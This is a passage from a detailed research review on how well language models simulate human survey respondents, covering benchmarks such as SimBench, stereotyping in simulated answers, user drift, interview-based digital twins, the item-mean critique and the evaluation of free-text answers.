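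*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) best illustrates how similar averages can hide other differences between simulated and real answers. In the study, ChatGPT adopted personas and rated 11 social and political groups on "feeling thermometers", which record how warmly a respondent feels toward a group. The average ratings came close to those in the American National Election Study. However, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) note in *Plausible but Not Valid*, the simulated data diverged from the human data in marginal effects, meaning how much a rating changes with a respondent's characteristics.

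### SimBench

These studies used different surveys, models and measures, so it was hard to tell whether their findings about language models conflicted or only their methods differed. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) put 20 datasets into one format and tested 45 models on them. The datasets include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality questionnaires, with participants from more than 130 countries. Given a description of a group, the models predicted what share of it would choose each option.

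The SimBench score uses TVD to measure how much closer a model gets to the real answers than a guess that gives every option an equal share. A score of 0 means the model did no better than that guess, and 100 means a perfect match. In the conscription example, guessing a third for each option has a TVD of 0.167 from the real answers. The simulation's TVD of 0.15 is 10 per cent smaller, so it would score 10. The published score divides by the equal-share guess's average TVD over the whole dataset, because on a single question that TVD is zero if real people split evenly.

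The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55, most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Even the leading models did worse than equal shares on a few datasets, including the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, so its score is a poor guide to the best simulation available now. There is some reason to expect newer models to do better, because larger models scored higher and, across eight models, the score correlated strongly with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning (r = 0.94).

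One problem may persist in newer models. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models, trained only to predict text, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which had been trained further to follow instructions and give replies people approve of. Tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but the benefit shrank steadily as human disagreement grew, and tuning did harm on the most divided questions. Tuning began to lower the score at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means all options are equally popular. The conscription example, with its 50, 30 and 20 per cent, has an entropy of 0.94.

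This matters for SAGE because SAGE is meant for questions on which people disagree. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that predicting text rewards a model for covering everything people might say, while tuning rewards it for settling on one good reply. The comparison is imperfect because the base models' answers came from word probabilities and the tuned models' answers came from percentages they wrote out. Tuning still helped on average. In a statistical decomposition, better instruction-following added 6.46 points and the narrower range of answers subtracted 1.74.

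Simulating specific groups was harder than simulating whole populations. When Hu and colleagues described a group by how religious it was, the average score was 9.91 points lower than for the general population on the same questions. The drop was 4.97 points for political affiliation or ideology, 1.50 for age and 1.24 for gender. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ most, so these figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary questions. But a user asking about conscription is likely to want to know about religious and political differences.

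### Comparison with simple baselines

Equal shares are an easy baseline to beat. Anyone who builds a simulation pool already has some survey data and could look up how people of a given age, education and party usually answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses that lookup table as its main baseline.

The comparison used ten questions from the General Social Survey, which covers the United States, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents in 63 countries. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models received demographic profiles of about 100 real respondents per question. The lookup table came from other respondents' answers in the same surveys. None of the models predicted individual Americans' answers better than the table did, and on the World Values Survey all were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

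The overall distributions looked much better. Their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real American answers was only 0.011 to 0.023 when the models gave a probability for each option, and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave a single answer per respondent. A developer who saw only the lower figures might conclude that the simulation was ready to use.

Chen and colleagues then measured how strongly a person's group determines the answer. They used η² (eta squared), the share of all variation in answers that lies between groups and not within them. It is 0 if every group has the same average, and 1 if everyone within each group answers alike. Their stereotyping index is the difference between the simulated and the real value:

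Δη² = η²(model) − η²(human)

The index was positive in both surveys for all four models. Among real Americans, political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but in the simulations they explained 60 to 69 per cent. For confidence in banks, the real figure was about 1.5 per cent and the simulated one reached about 67 per cent. Sonnet, the more capable of the two Claude models, exaggerated more than Haiku.

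These differences change what someone would report about the groups. When Sonnet gave single answers, the typical simulated gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real gap in the American survey and 2.5 times in the international one. The simulated answers put the wrong group at the extreme in half of the American comparisons and 72 per cent of the international ones. In one international comparison, real views on whether the government should provide for people differed by less than 5 points between education levels, but simulated views differed by 74 points.

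Some of this may come from the method. The gap between the highest and lowest group tends to be too large in small samples, and the simulated samples were much smaller than the real ones, though sample size can't explain a change from 1.5 per cent to 67 per cent. The prompt also asked for a prediction of how "this specific person" would answer. If 55 per cent of conservatives and 45 per cent of liberals trust banks, the best guess is yes for every conservative and no for every liberal, so even an accurate forecaster would produce a total split. Both effects could also occur in a SAGE pool, which contains a limited number of simulated persons who each give one answer.

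Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested relations between answers more thoroughly, but on a narrower group of people. They used data from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about change at their workplace, their engagement and their performance. The researchers gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 of these respondents and combined measures of distributions, correlations, reliability and differences between groups into one similarity score. The best model scored 0.81, while the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. The researchers also tested a Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that imitates each question's distribution and the correlations between questions without using a language model. It scored 0.82 after being fitted to other respondents' answers.

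The simulated employees also used less of the answer scale. The standard deviation of each simulated employee's answers averaged 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for real employees. A statistical model trained on simulated answers and tested on real employees predicted less accurately than guessing the average would have. The simulated data also showed a statistically significant indirect effect on four of seven causal pathways where the human data showed none.

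The audit shows that models do not exaggerate every group difference, contrary to the pattern in the other benchmark. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one attribute in a profile and left everything else the same. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved the simulated answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. For education, the simulated difference was 0.33 and the real one was 0.44. One plausible reason is that attitudes to a reorganisation have fewer political associations than attitudes to gender roles or immigration. If so, exaggeration is most likely on normative questions, though a single Lithuanian sample, three-quarters of it women, is weak evidence for that.

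### Models trained on survey results

The studies above prompt general-purpose models. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, instead trained an open-weight model on more than 12 million published answer distributions for groups in about 40 European countries. The model receives the national result for a question and predicts how the answers of a group, such as women under 30, differ from it.

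Imam compared it with three guesses that need no language model. The first is that every group answers like the nation. The second starts from the national result and adds the group's last published gap from it. The third, a demographic statistical model, instead adds the group's typical gap on earlier questions with the same answer format. The table gives the average TVD, where lower is better. Imam tested the two Claude models on a sample of 1,000 "cells", each containing one group's answers to one new question.

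| Forecast | 278 held-out questions | Sample of 1,000 new-question cells |
|---|---|---|
| National figure | 0.0556 | not reported |
| National figure plus last published gap | 0.0554 | not reported |
| Demographic statistical model | 0.0509 | not reported |
| Imam's model | 0.0449 | 0.0468 |
| Claude Opus 5 | not reported | 0.0369 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not reported | 0.0331 |

The trained model's error is 12 per cent lower than the statistical model's and 19 per cent lower than the national figure's. The absolute gain is small. With the national figure, between five and six answers in every 100 are in the wrong place, and the trained model corrects about one of them. Almost all of the 278 questions come from survey series that appeared in the training data, though the questions themselves did not.

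The second column is more relevant to SAGE, whose users will ask questions that no survey has included. On new questions, the two general-purpose models were clearly more accurate than the one trained for the task. Broad knowledge of people and issues seems to transfer better to unfamiliar questions than a large record of past answers does. Another possible explanation is that some of these survey results were in the Claude models' training data.

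Imam's model did worse than the national figure on surveys outside the series it was trained on. On a study of attitudes to migration, its distance was 0.0508, compared with 0.0422 for the national figure. On a separate social attitudes survey, the distances were 0.0815 and 0.0795. Adjusting for age, sex or education had helped on surveys from the training series, but it made the forecast worse here. Imam founded the company that sells a product based on the model and has published neither the weights nor the training data, so nobody else can fully reproduce the results.

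All of the forecasts in the table started from the real national result. That makes the task much easier than SAGE's, because a new question has no national result. Imam's model depends heavily on its starting point. In a simulated metro closure, 11.8 per cent of riders changed their behaviour when the model started from a conventional estimate. Without one, 45 per cent did, and the model's answers hardly changed with the length of the delay. No one can check either figure yet, because the closure has not happened. A developer could get a starting point for a new question by asking a small number of real people, as a later section discusses.

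*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the missing variation in simulated answers. The researchers trained their model, Chiron, partly on personal records and partly on 63 social science experiments. Individual answers from experiments are rarely public, so they invented respondents whose answers matched the published averages, standard deviations and effects, and trained the model to produce similarly varied answers.

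Chiron was tested on 15 other experiments, with effects measured as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Its average error was 0.224, compared with between 1.254 and 3.895 for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). Chiron also got the direction of the effect right in 90.5 per cent of 42 cases.

The formula for d may explain why those frontier errors are so large. If a treatment moves the average answer by 0.3 points and the standard deviation is 1, d is 0.3. A simulation with the correct difference but a standard deviation of 0.1 would give a d of 3. A model can therefore do badly on this measure mainly because its simulated people are too alike, even when it predicts the averages well.

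Chiron's result is good evidence that training can restore much of the lost variety. But the error of 0.224 comes from 25 effects in eight studies, and it is still about the size of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect. The simulated respondents also only have to match published totals. Ye and colleagues have shown that these respondents can vary by the right amount, but not that they vary in the right ways, which is harder to achieve.

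### The same question, asked differently

A language model writes text, so researchers need a procedure for turning its output into a choice among survey options. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight such procedures to test whether the choice of procedure matters. They generated 32 million simulated responses with ten open-weight models, using surveys on the 2016 American election, the German elections of 2017 and 2025, and social and cultural change in the United States.

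Three of the eight methods read the probability that the model assigns to each option as its next word. Another three force the output into a fixed format, which contains either one option, reasoning followed by an option, or a probability for every option. The last two let the model answer freely and then have the same model classify its answer.

The most popular method, reading the probability of the first word, was among the worst. For groups of voters in the 2025 German election, asking the model for a probability for every party lowered the TVD by about 0.30 compared with that method, after adjusting for differences between models and option formats. That survey was probably conducted too late for its results to be in the models' training data, so memory probably doesn't explain the improvement. In the 2016 American survey, the same change made no significant difference. Having a model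 reason before answering did not reliably help.

The method also affected how stable the answers were. Ahnert and colleagues presented the options as full text or as letters, and in the original or reversed order. They measured agreement among the four versions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-word probabilities, 0.74 when the model had to name one option, and 0.76 when it answered freely and its answer was then classified. This is mildly encouraging for SAGE, whose simulated persons answer in their own words. But free answers were not always more accurate, and in the American election survey they matched groups of voters significantly worse than first-word probabilities did.

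Newer commercial models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the options, about 10 per cent of the Claude models' predictions changed on the American survey, and 14 to 23 per cent changed on the international one. Repeating the same prompt on the American survey changed only 1 to 3 per cent of predictions. Describing the person in a sentence instead of a bulleted list changed about 9 per cent. Real respondents are also sensitive to the order of options, so it would be unrealistic to expect no change at all. Still, a result of "six of ten simulated residents" could become five or seven after a change that no user would notice.

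### User drift

Changing the words around a question can change who the model is simulating, as well as which answer that person gives. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this change of person "user drift" in *The Illusion of Intervention*. A short description such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves out nearly everything about the person, and the model fills the gaps from whatever else it reads. If a health coaching program talks to him about exercise in technical terms, the model may start to write as a serious athlete would, whereas general terms may lead it to write as someone less active.

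In an experiment with real people, random assignment prevents this. The same kinds of people see both versions, and the coach's wording doesn't change who is an athlete. A language model learns from ordinary text, in which athletes have more technical conversations about exercise, so a technical conversation is evidence that the speaker is an athlete. Lin and colleagues express this as a difference between two averages. A proper experiment averages the answers over a fixed population, whose traits follow P(X | L), where L is the stated description and X is everything else about the person. The simulation averages over P(X | A, L), where A is the version of the text the person has just read, so the population depends on A.

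As a hypothetical example, suppose a prompt describes a 45-year-old woman without mentioning her party, and that 60 per cent of conservatives and 30 per cent of progressives favour conscription, whatever they have just read. If an opening line about defending the country makes the model write as a conservative 70 per cent of the time and as a progressive otherwise, simulated support is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51 per cent. If a line about personal freedom lowers the conservative share to 40 per cent, support is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42 per cent. The wording appears to have shifted opinion by 9 points, but it only changed how often the model wrote as a conservative.

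Lin and colleagues tested for drift by asking the simulated people about traits that a leading statement could not change, such as race and citizenship, and about stable political traits such as party. In the survey test, they specified only age and sex, put one of two leading statements before an OpinionQA question, and used TVD to compare the simulated people's traits under the two statements. They reported substantial differences across the models they tested, which included Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B. Part of each difference is noise, because even two identical groups would differ somewhat by chance with limited trials. But the estimated effects also changed when the researchers filled in missing traits, which noise in the trait measure would not explain.

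That remedy works by asking the simulated person for further details and then adding the same details to the descriptions of both versions. In the survey test it reduced drift, but the choice of details mattered. Adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased drift in several models. Adding religion, and then answers to questions closely related to the topic, reduced it. GPT-OSS-20B showed little improvement when the simulated users talked about books and films.

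SAGE is prone to this problem because users write prompts in their own words and often reveal which answer they expect. Given the same ten descriptions, a model might simulate quite different people when asked "Should we force young people into the army?" than when asked "Should everyone do their bit for national defence?" Kraiczy and colleagues included participants' own statements in their political simulations, which should leave less room for drift than age and sex do, at least on topics close to those statements. If a person is described only by their views on campus protests, the wording of a question about inheritance can still strongly affect who the model simulates.

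### Individuals and reasons

A simulation can reproduce the distribution of answers in a survey even if it uses no information about individual respondents. Suppose that 60 per cent of a population favours conscription, and that each simulated person says yes with a probability of 60 per cent, whoever they represent. In a large sample, the two distributions will match almost exactly. Yet only 52 per cent of the simulated people will agree with their real counterparts, barely more than if they had answered by tossing a coin (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

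Better demographic descriptions help only up to a point, because some people do not vote as their descriptions would suggest. In the 2016 American survey, the hardest cases Ahnert and colleagues found included a strong Democrat from California who reported voting for Trump and a very conservative, strongly Republican Texan who reported voting for Clinton. A statistical model gave each vote a probability of almost zero. To test whether a simulation can reproduce such people's answers, researchers have to give it more information about each person and compare its answers with that person's, as the studies in the next section do.

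Answers to closed-ended questions also show what people choose but not why. In the earlier example, 40 per cent of adults oppose mandatory service, and a tenth of those opponents are pacifists. A simulation in which all 40 per cent objected to the cost and none were pacifists would still match the survey's "no" column exactly.

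## Studies of the same individuals, simulated and real

To compare a simulated person with the real one, researchers collect a lot of material about someone, such as a long interview or answers to several hundred questions. They build the simulation from part of this material and hold back the person's answers to other questions. The simulation then answers those questions, and the researchers check how often its answers match the person's.

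High agreement between simulated and real individuals is weaker evidence that the simulation captures each person than it seems, because people agree with one another about many things. SAGE queries simulated individuals to show in its reply how their views differ, so each one has to resemble the person it simulates more than it resembles other people.

### Simulations built from interviews

The best-known study of this kind is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. It asked about their life stories and their views on social issues, following a script that sociologists had written for the American Voices Project, and added its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words.

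The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

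### What "85 per cent as accurate" means

The simulations chose the same survey answer as the real person 68.85 per cent of the time, while the participants repeated their own earlier answers 81.25 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, which is why Park and colleagues reported that the simulations replicated people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did.

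This calculation, called test–retest normalisation, is a reasonable way to allow for people who misread a question, change their minds or never had a firm view, since no simulation could predict such answers reliably. But the ratio looks impressive partly because even crude guesses produce high ratios.

In a 2026 revision of the study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 after removing 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. They also tried simulations built from survey answers, and from the interview and survey answers together. The last column of the table shows each accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency.

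| Method | Accuracy (%) | Normalised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 | 44 |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3 | 75 |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4 | 76 |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4 | 87 |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8 | 92 |
| Participants, two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 |

Guessing the most common answer for everyone scores 75 per cent after normalisation, without using any information about individuals. A fairer measure is how much of the 20.2-point gap between that guess and the participants' own consistency each method closes. The interview simulations closed half of the gap, the combined simulations two thirds, and the demographic simulations only about a twentieth.

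A simulation can match participants' answers more often than the participants match their own. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90 per cent of the time. Two of their answers will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a simulation that always gives their usual answer will be right 90 per cent of the time. A normalised score of 100 per cent would therefore still leave room for improvement.

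### A high score with no minorities

Suppose ten people answer five yes-or-no questions about national service. On each question, eight agree and two dissent, and the dissenters are different people each time, so everyone dissents once. A simulation that gives everyone the majority answer gets four of each person's five answers right. Its accuracy is 80 per cent, and if people repeat their own answers 90 per cent of the time, its normalised accuracy is 89 per cent. But it has removed every dissenting opinion, so a SAGE reply based on it would report that everyone agrees on all five questions.

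Another simulation might predict two dissenters on each question but always pick the wrong two people. It gets four people wrong each time, the two real dissenters and the two it mislabels, so its accuracy is only 60 per cent. A user would still learn from it, correctly, that a fifth of the group dissents. Accuracy on individual answers can therefore be higher for the simulation that is worse for SAGE's purpose.

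### Whether a simulation resembles its own original

Park and colleagues tested for this problem in their revised study by comparing simulations of 200 participants with the real people and with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. The demographic simulations agreed with the generic one 75 per cent of the time and with the real person 61 per cent. When the simulations also had the interview and survey answers, they agreed with the generic one 64 per cent of the time and with the real person 73 per cent.

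The richer material also reduced the exaggerated patterns that the survey studies had found across groups. The average correlation between people's attitudes and their political ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in the demographic simulations, and 0.38 in the simulations that used interviews and survey answers. The spread of simulated answers rose from 70 to 87 per cent of the real spread. These are large improvements, but a pool built this way would still make people look more partisan and more alike than they are.

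Richer material did not improve predictions of choices in the economic games, in which participants decided how much money to share or whether to trust a partner. None of the simulations built from prompts predicted these choices more closely than the average choice did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money is at stake. This matters less for SAGE, which asks for people's judgements and doesn't need to predict their behaviour. But if a simulated person says they would gladly serve a year in the army, that is weak evidence that the real person would.

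The researchers paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, so paying 1,000 participants would cost about $60,000. Shorter interviews might be enough, since accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent when the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript.

### The item-mean critique

Most simulations of individuals do little more than predict the average answer to each question, according to Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. To test this, they divide each answer into the item mean, the average human answer to that question, and the deviation, how far the person's answer lies from that average.

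For example, suppose that support for conscription averages 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that Maria's answer is 20. Her deviation is −40. If her simulation answers 55, its deviation is −5, so it has captured the direction of her disagreement but very little of its size. The score that Ahn and colleagues use, de-meaned R², is the squared correlation between real and simulated deviations across all people and questions:

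R² = [corr(z − m, ẑ − m)]²

Here z is the person's answer, ẑ is the simulated answer and m is the item mean. A simulation that predicts m for everyone gets no credit on this measure, because its deviations from m are all zero.

Ahn and colleagues applied the test to predictions from four datasets. In Twin-2K-500, 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions over four rounds. Tianyi Peng and colleagues then used these records to predict how people from the same pool would answer in 19 new studies, which Ahn and colleagues call the Megastudy. SocSci210 collects 210 social science experiments. The fourth dataset contains GPT-3's predictions for an American election survey, taken from the original silicon-sample paper. The table compares each simulation's accuracy with that of a baseline that predicts that each person will give the average of the other participants' answers. Accuracies can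 be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Dataset | Simulation's accuracy | Average answer's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| Megastudy | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| SocSci210 | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |
| Election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |

In every comparison, the average answer predicted individuals' answers more accurately than the simulation did. In Twin-2K-500, participants repeated their own answers with an accuracy of 81.63 per cent. Normalised by that figure, the simulation's accuracy was 89 per cent, while the average answer, which contains no information about the individual, reached 92.6 per cent.

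A low R² could mean that people's deviations are mostly noise. This can be checked in Twin-2K-500, whose participants answered some of the questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61.2 per cent of the variance in deviations was stable, which is the most that any simulation could explain. The simulation's 5.28 per cent is about 9 per cent of that limit. Squaring makes the result look somewhat worse than it is, since the simulation's correlation of 0.23 is nearly a third of the limit of 0.78.

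Of the 61.2 percentage points of stable variance, 6.4 came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people, and 54.8 came from reactions to individual questions. The simulation recovered about a tenth of the variance from reactions to individual questions. The same people's earlier answers recovered 58 per cent of it, so much of it was predictable in principle.

The simulations' small predictive power was specific to the individual participant. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the Megastudy predictions to other participants 10,000 times, R² fell from 4.44 per cent to at most 0.036 per cent. R² also rose with more detailed descriptions, from 0.10 per cent with no description to 2.19 per cent with demographics and 4.44 per cent with a participant's full record.

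Part of the problem may be how models use the records. Using the same records, ridge regression, a simple statistical method, reached an R² of 9 per cent on the Megastudy and 15.35 per cent on Twin-2K-500, although it also learned from other participants' answers to the question. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) similarly attributes the bottleneck more to working out which earlier answers matter for a new question than to the number of answers.

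Further training on human answers made individuals harder to recognise from their simulated answers. In the Megastudy, it raised the spread of simulated answers from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, but the question-specific variance that the model recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points. The trained model varied its answers about as much as people do, but it had not learned who held which view. The tests of Chiron in the previous section had not ruled this out.

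### How far the findings conflict

The combined simulations of Park and colleagues beat the most common answer by 13.5 points, while all four simulations that Ahn and colleagues tested did worse than the average answer. Better models alone probably don't explain the difference, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1 in the Megastudy.

A more likely explanation is how closely the material about each person relates to the questions. The General Social Survey asks about work, religion, family and politics, which people also discuss when they tell their life story. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give a basis for inferring the answers to about four more. The simulations built from surveys had answers to other questions from the same survey, some on similar subjects.

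The results of Ahn and colleagues also vary by subject in a way that fits this explanation. The simulation recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific variance on ten questions about participants' support for policies, but less than 1 per cent on 29 other questions. This is relatively encouraging for prompts about conscription, though even on policy questions the simulation missed most of what was distinctive about each person. Because fidelity varies by subject, a developer can't measure it once for a pool and assume that it holds for every prompt.

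Comparing simulations with the average answer is unfair in one respect, because calculating the average requires real answers to the question, and a new prompt has none. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built simulations from the same people's earlier answers and left out such baselines for this reason. A simulation that estimates the average well would be useful where nobody has run a survey. But a developer who claims to represent individuals has to show that the simulations capture more than the average.

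How accurately SAGE must simulate each individual depends on whom the reply is about. If a simulation assigned the right mix of views to the wrong people, a reply about all adults could still be accurate. The same error would make a reply about people of call-up age inaccurate, because the simulation would have assigned some of their views to pensioners.

Other studies also found that models fall back on typical answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built simulations from a long-running socio-economic survey. According to Ahn and colleagues, it found that a model with no description of the person got many answers right just by giving the most common one. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) asked models to estimate people's personality traits from their writing. The estimates often stayed close to the population average, which kept the average error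 low but made people with unusually high or low scores look ordinary.

Researchers rarely check for this problem. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that use simulated answers and found only six that compared them with each participant's answers to several questions. None of the six reported the average-answer baseline. YouGov, Kantar and several start-ups already sell synthetic survey responses, according to *Aplaud* (2026). Park and three of his co-authors founded or hold shares in Simile, a company that develops simulations of people.

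### Survey answers in place of interviews

Many countries already have surveys that ask the same people hundreds of questions, so a developer could build a pool without new interviews. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, tested this with the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, which covers people over 50. They simulated respondents from France, Germany and Spain in two ways. Demographic agents received seven attributes, such as age, income and education. Survey-anchored agents received about 175 of the person's own answers, which included those seven attributes. Because privacy rules kept the data off commercial servers, the researchers ran a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, locally.

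The additional answers brought the simulated distributions closer to the real ones, reducing the average total variation distance across 15 questions from 0.42 to 0.28. Individual predictions also improved, but often remained weak. On the question of how likely people were to be working full-time after 63, the correlation between simulated and real answers rose from 0.08 to 0.28. A random forest, a standard statistical method trained on other people's answers to that question, reached 0.44. The agents' material omitted only the target question, so they still had closely related questions to draw on.

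Both kinds of agent showed more knowledge than the people they simulated. When asked how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10 per cent interest, the demographic agents almost always gave the correct answer, €2,420, while many real respondents got it wrong or didn't know. The survey-anchored agents made more mistakes, but still far fewer than people did. In a SAGE pool, simulated citizens could similarly show a better understanding of the costs of conscription than the public does, and give better-informed reasons.

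The researchers also tried to reproduce an earlier American study of what leads people to save for retirement. That study had found that financial knowledge, risk tolerance and attention to the future interact, so the effect of one on saving depends on the others. Garzón and colleagues stress that only the survey-anchored agents showed statistically significant interactions of this kind, but some of these differed from the original findings. The interaction between risk tolerance and attention to the future reversed direction, with a coefficient of 0.13 in the original and −0.09 in the simulation. The simulation also showed an interaction between knowledge and attention to the future that the original study had not found.

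### Simulators trained on what individuals wrote

In all of these simulations, the simulated people pick from listed options, whereas SAGE's answer in their own words. HumanLM, the simulator that Kraiczy and colleagues use for personal advice, learns from real people's comments. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) object to the usual approach of training a model to reproduce a person's exact words. If a user often uses emojis, such a model learns to add emojis but may miss whether the user supports or opposes the policy under discussion.

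HumanLM instead learns to infer the states behind a user's comment. Given a post and a user, the model describes one of six states: the user's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion or way of communicating. It might write "disagrees with the policy" or "feels for the victims". A second language model compares several attempts with the real comment and gives each a score from 0 to 1, which is used in reinforcement learning. The model also learns to write the full comment after reasoning about these states.

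The test posts were newer than the training posts. On Reddit comments about personal problems, HumanLM scored 25.6 out of 100 for matching the real reply, compared with 23.8 for the best alternative. On political blog posts, it scored 12.6, compared with 10.9. A language model assigns these scores, so they are not percentages of correct replies, but Wu and colleagues call the task extremely challenging.

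In the HumanLM study, 111 people also replied to a Reddit post and then compared their reply with three simulated ones. Of these participants, 55.9 per cent rated HumanLM's version "mostly similar" or "nearly identical" to their own, and 45 per cent said the same of the best alternative. The item-mean critique also applies here. If most people would tell the poster to apologise, they will rate a simulation that says so as similar to their own reply. A stricter test would be to also show participants a simulation of someone else's reply and check whether they rate it lower.

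*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) runs a test of this type on conversations between users and AI assistants. The researchers generated a description of a user's behaviour from one conversation and used it to simulate the same user in another conversation on a new task. They then repeated the simulation with a description of another user, chosen at random. The user's own description worked better with every trained model used to write the descriptions. This is direct evidence that a simulation can carry over something specific to a person, but the evidence is about how people behave in a chat, which may transfer more easily than their moral or political views.

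HumanLM's training may not transfer far beyond comments. *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant built on a smaller model. The variant scored 5.3 on political comments, compared with 2.4 for the same model without the training. But when the task was to predict which chatbot reply a person would prefer, the training raised accuracy only from 62.4 to 62.6 per cent on one dataset and from 38.9 to 39.1 per cent on another.

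Zhao and colleagues propose training models on prediction markets, where people bet on events and prices move as bettors react to news. Their model, macro2mind, learns to forecast these prices by naming the groups likely to be trading, working out how each would interpret the news, and estimating how the groups would respond to one another. This training uses no data about individuals. On political comments, macro2mind scored 3.4, better than its base model but worse than the HumanLM variant, which had been trained on such comments.

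The researchers then used macro2mind to invent questions and answers for 600 Twin-2K-500 participants, and trained another small model on them. That model's accuracy on 100 people it had not seen rose from 44.5 to 60 per cent, compared with 46.8 per cent when the untrained base model produced the training data. However, macro2mind had also received the distribution of real answers when it wrote the data. Without a comparison against the average answer, it is unclear whether the model became more accurate because it learned more about the population or because it got better at predicting the 100 individuals.

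## Studies of free-text answers

Most of the evidence so far comes from people and models choosing among listed options, but SAGE collects judgements in people's own words. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Open for Opinion?* that researchers should also test simulations with free-text answers. Of the 53 studies they reviewed that compare language models with human subjects, eleven included any free text and only four relied mainly on it.

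### The case for open-ended questions

A list of options shows respondents which answers the researcher had in mind. Suppose a survey on conscription offers defence, cost and personal liberty as reasons. A woman who objects because her son looks after his disabled father has to pick the nearest option or skip the question. An open question lets her give her own reason, which the researcher may not have thought of. Survey methodologists have known this for decades, and Ma and colleagues draw on their work. But open questions can also lead more people to say "don't know" or refuse to answer.

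It is less clear that these benefits carry over to language models. Ma and colleagues expect open-ended prompts to bring out views that nobody anticipated, including those of people whom surveys rarely reach. But an unexpected reason from a simulation, unlike one from a real respondent, may not be held by anyone. They also suggest using the written reasons to check whether an answer fits the simulated person, which would catch incoherent simulations but not coherent stereotypes. Their paper reports no experiments, and they leave open whether the biases found with multiple-choice questions grow or shrink in free text.

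### When two answers count as the same

If 100 people explain their views on conscription, they will write 100 different texts. Simulated answers are unlikely to match any of them word for word, so even an excellent simulation would have a total variation distance of 1, the worst possible score. Researchers therefore need a rule for when two texts give the same answer, and the measured distance depends heavily on that rule.

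The simplest rule counts shared words. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) gives an example in which this rule would rate two opposing statements as more similar than two that agree. The first statement says that something "should be legal" and continues, "Religion has no place in politics if we truly want to be free." The second changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place." The third agrees with the first in different words: "To ensure true freedom, it's crucial that legislation remains secular, without religious influence."

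The first two statements share 14 of 18 distinct words, a similarity of 0.78, although they take opposite sides. The first and third share only the word "to" out of 28 distinct words, a similarity of 0.04.

Semantic similarity is meant to measure how close texts are in meaning, even when their wording differs. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. But a standard model, sentence-T5-XL, gave the statement with the opposite view a higher score (0.87) than the one that agreed (0.82). Developers mostly train such models for tasks like search, where texts for and against legalisation are both good results for the same query.

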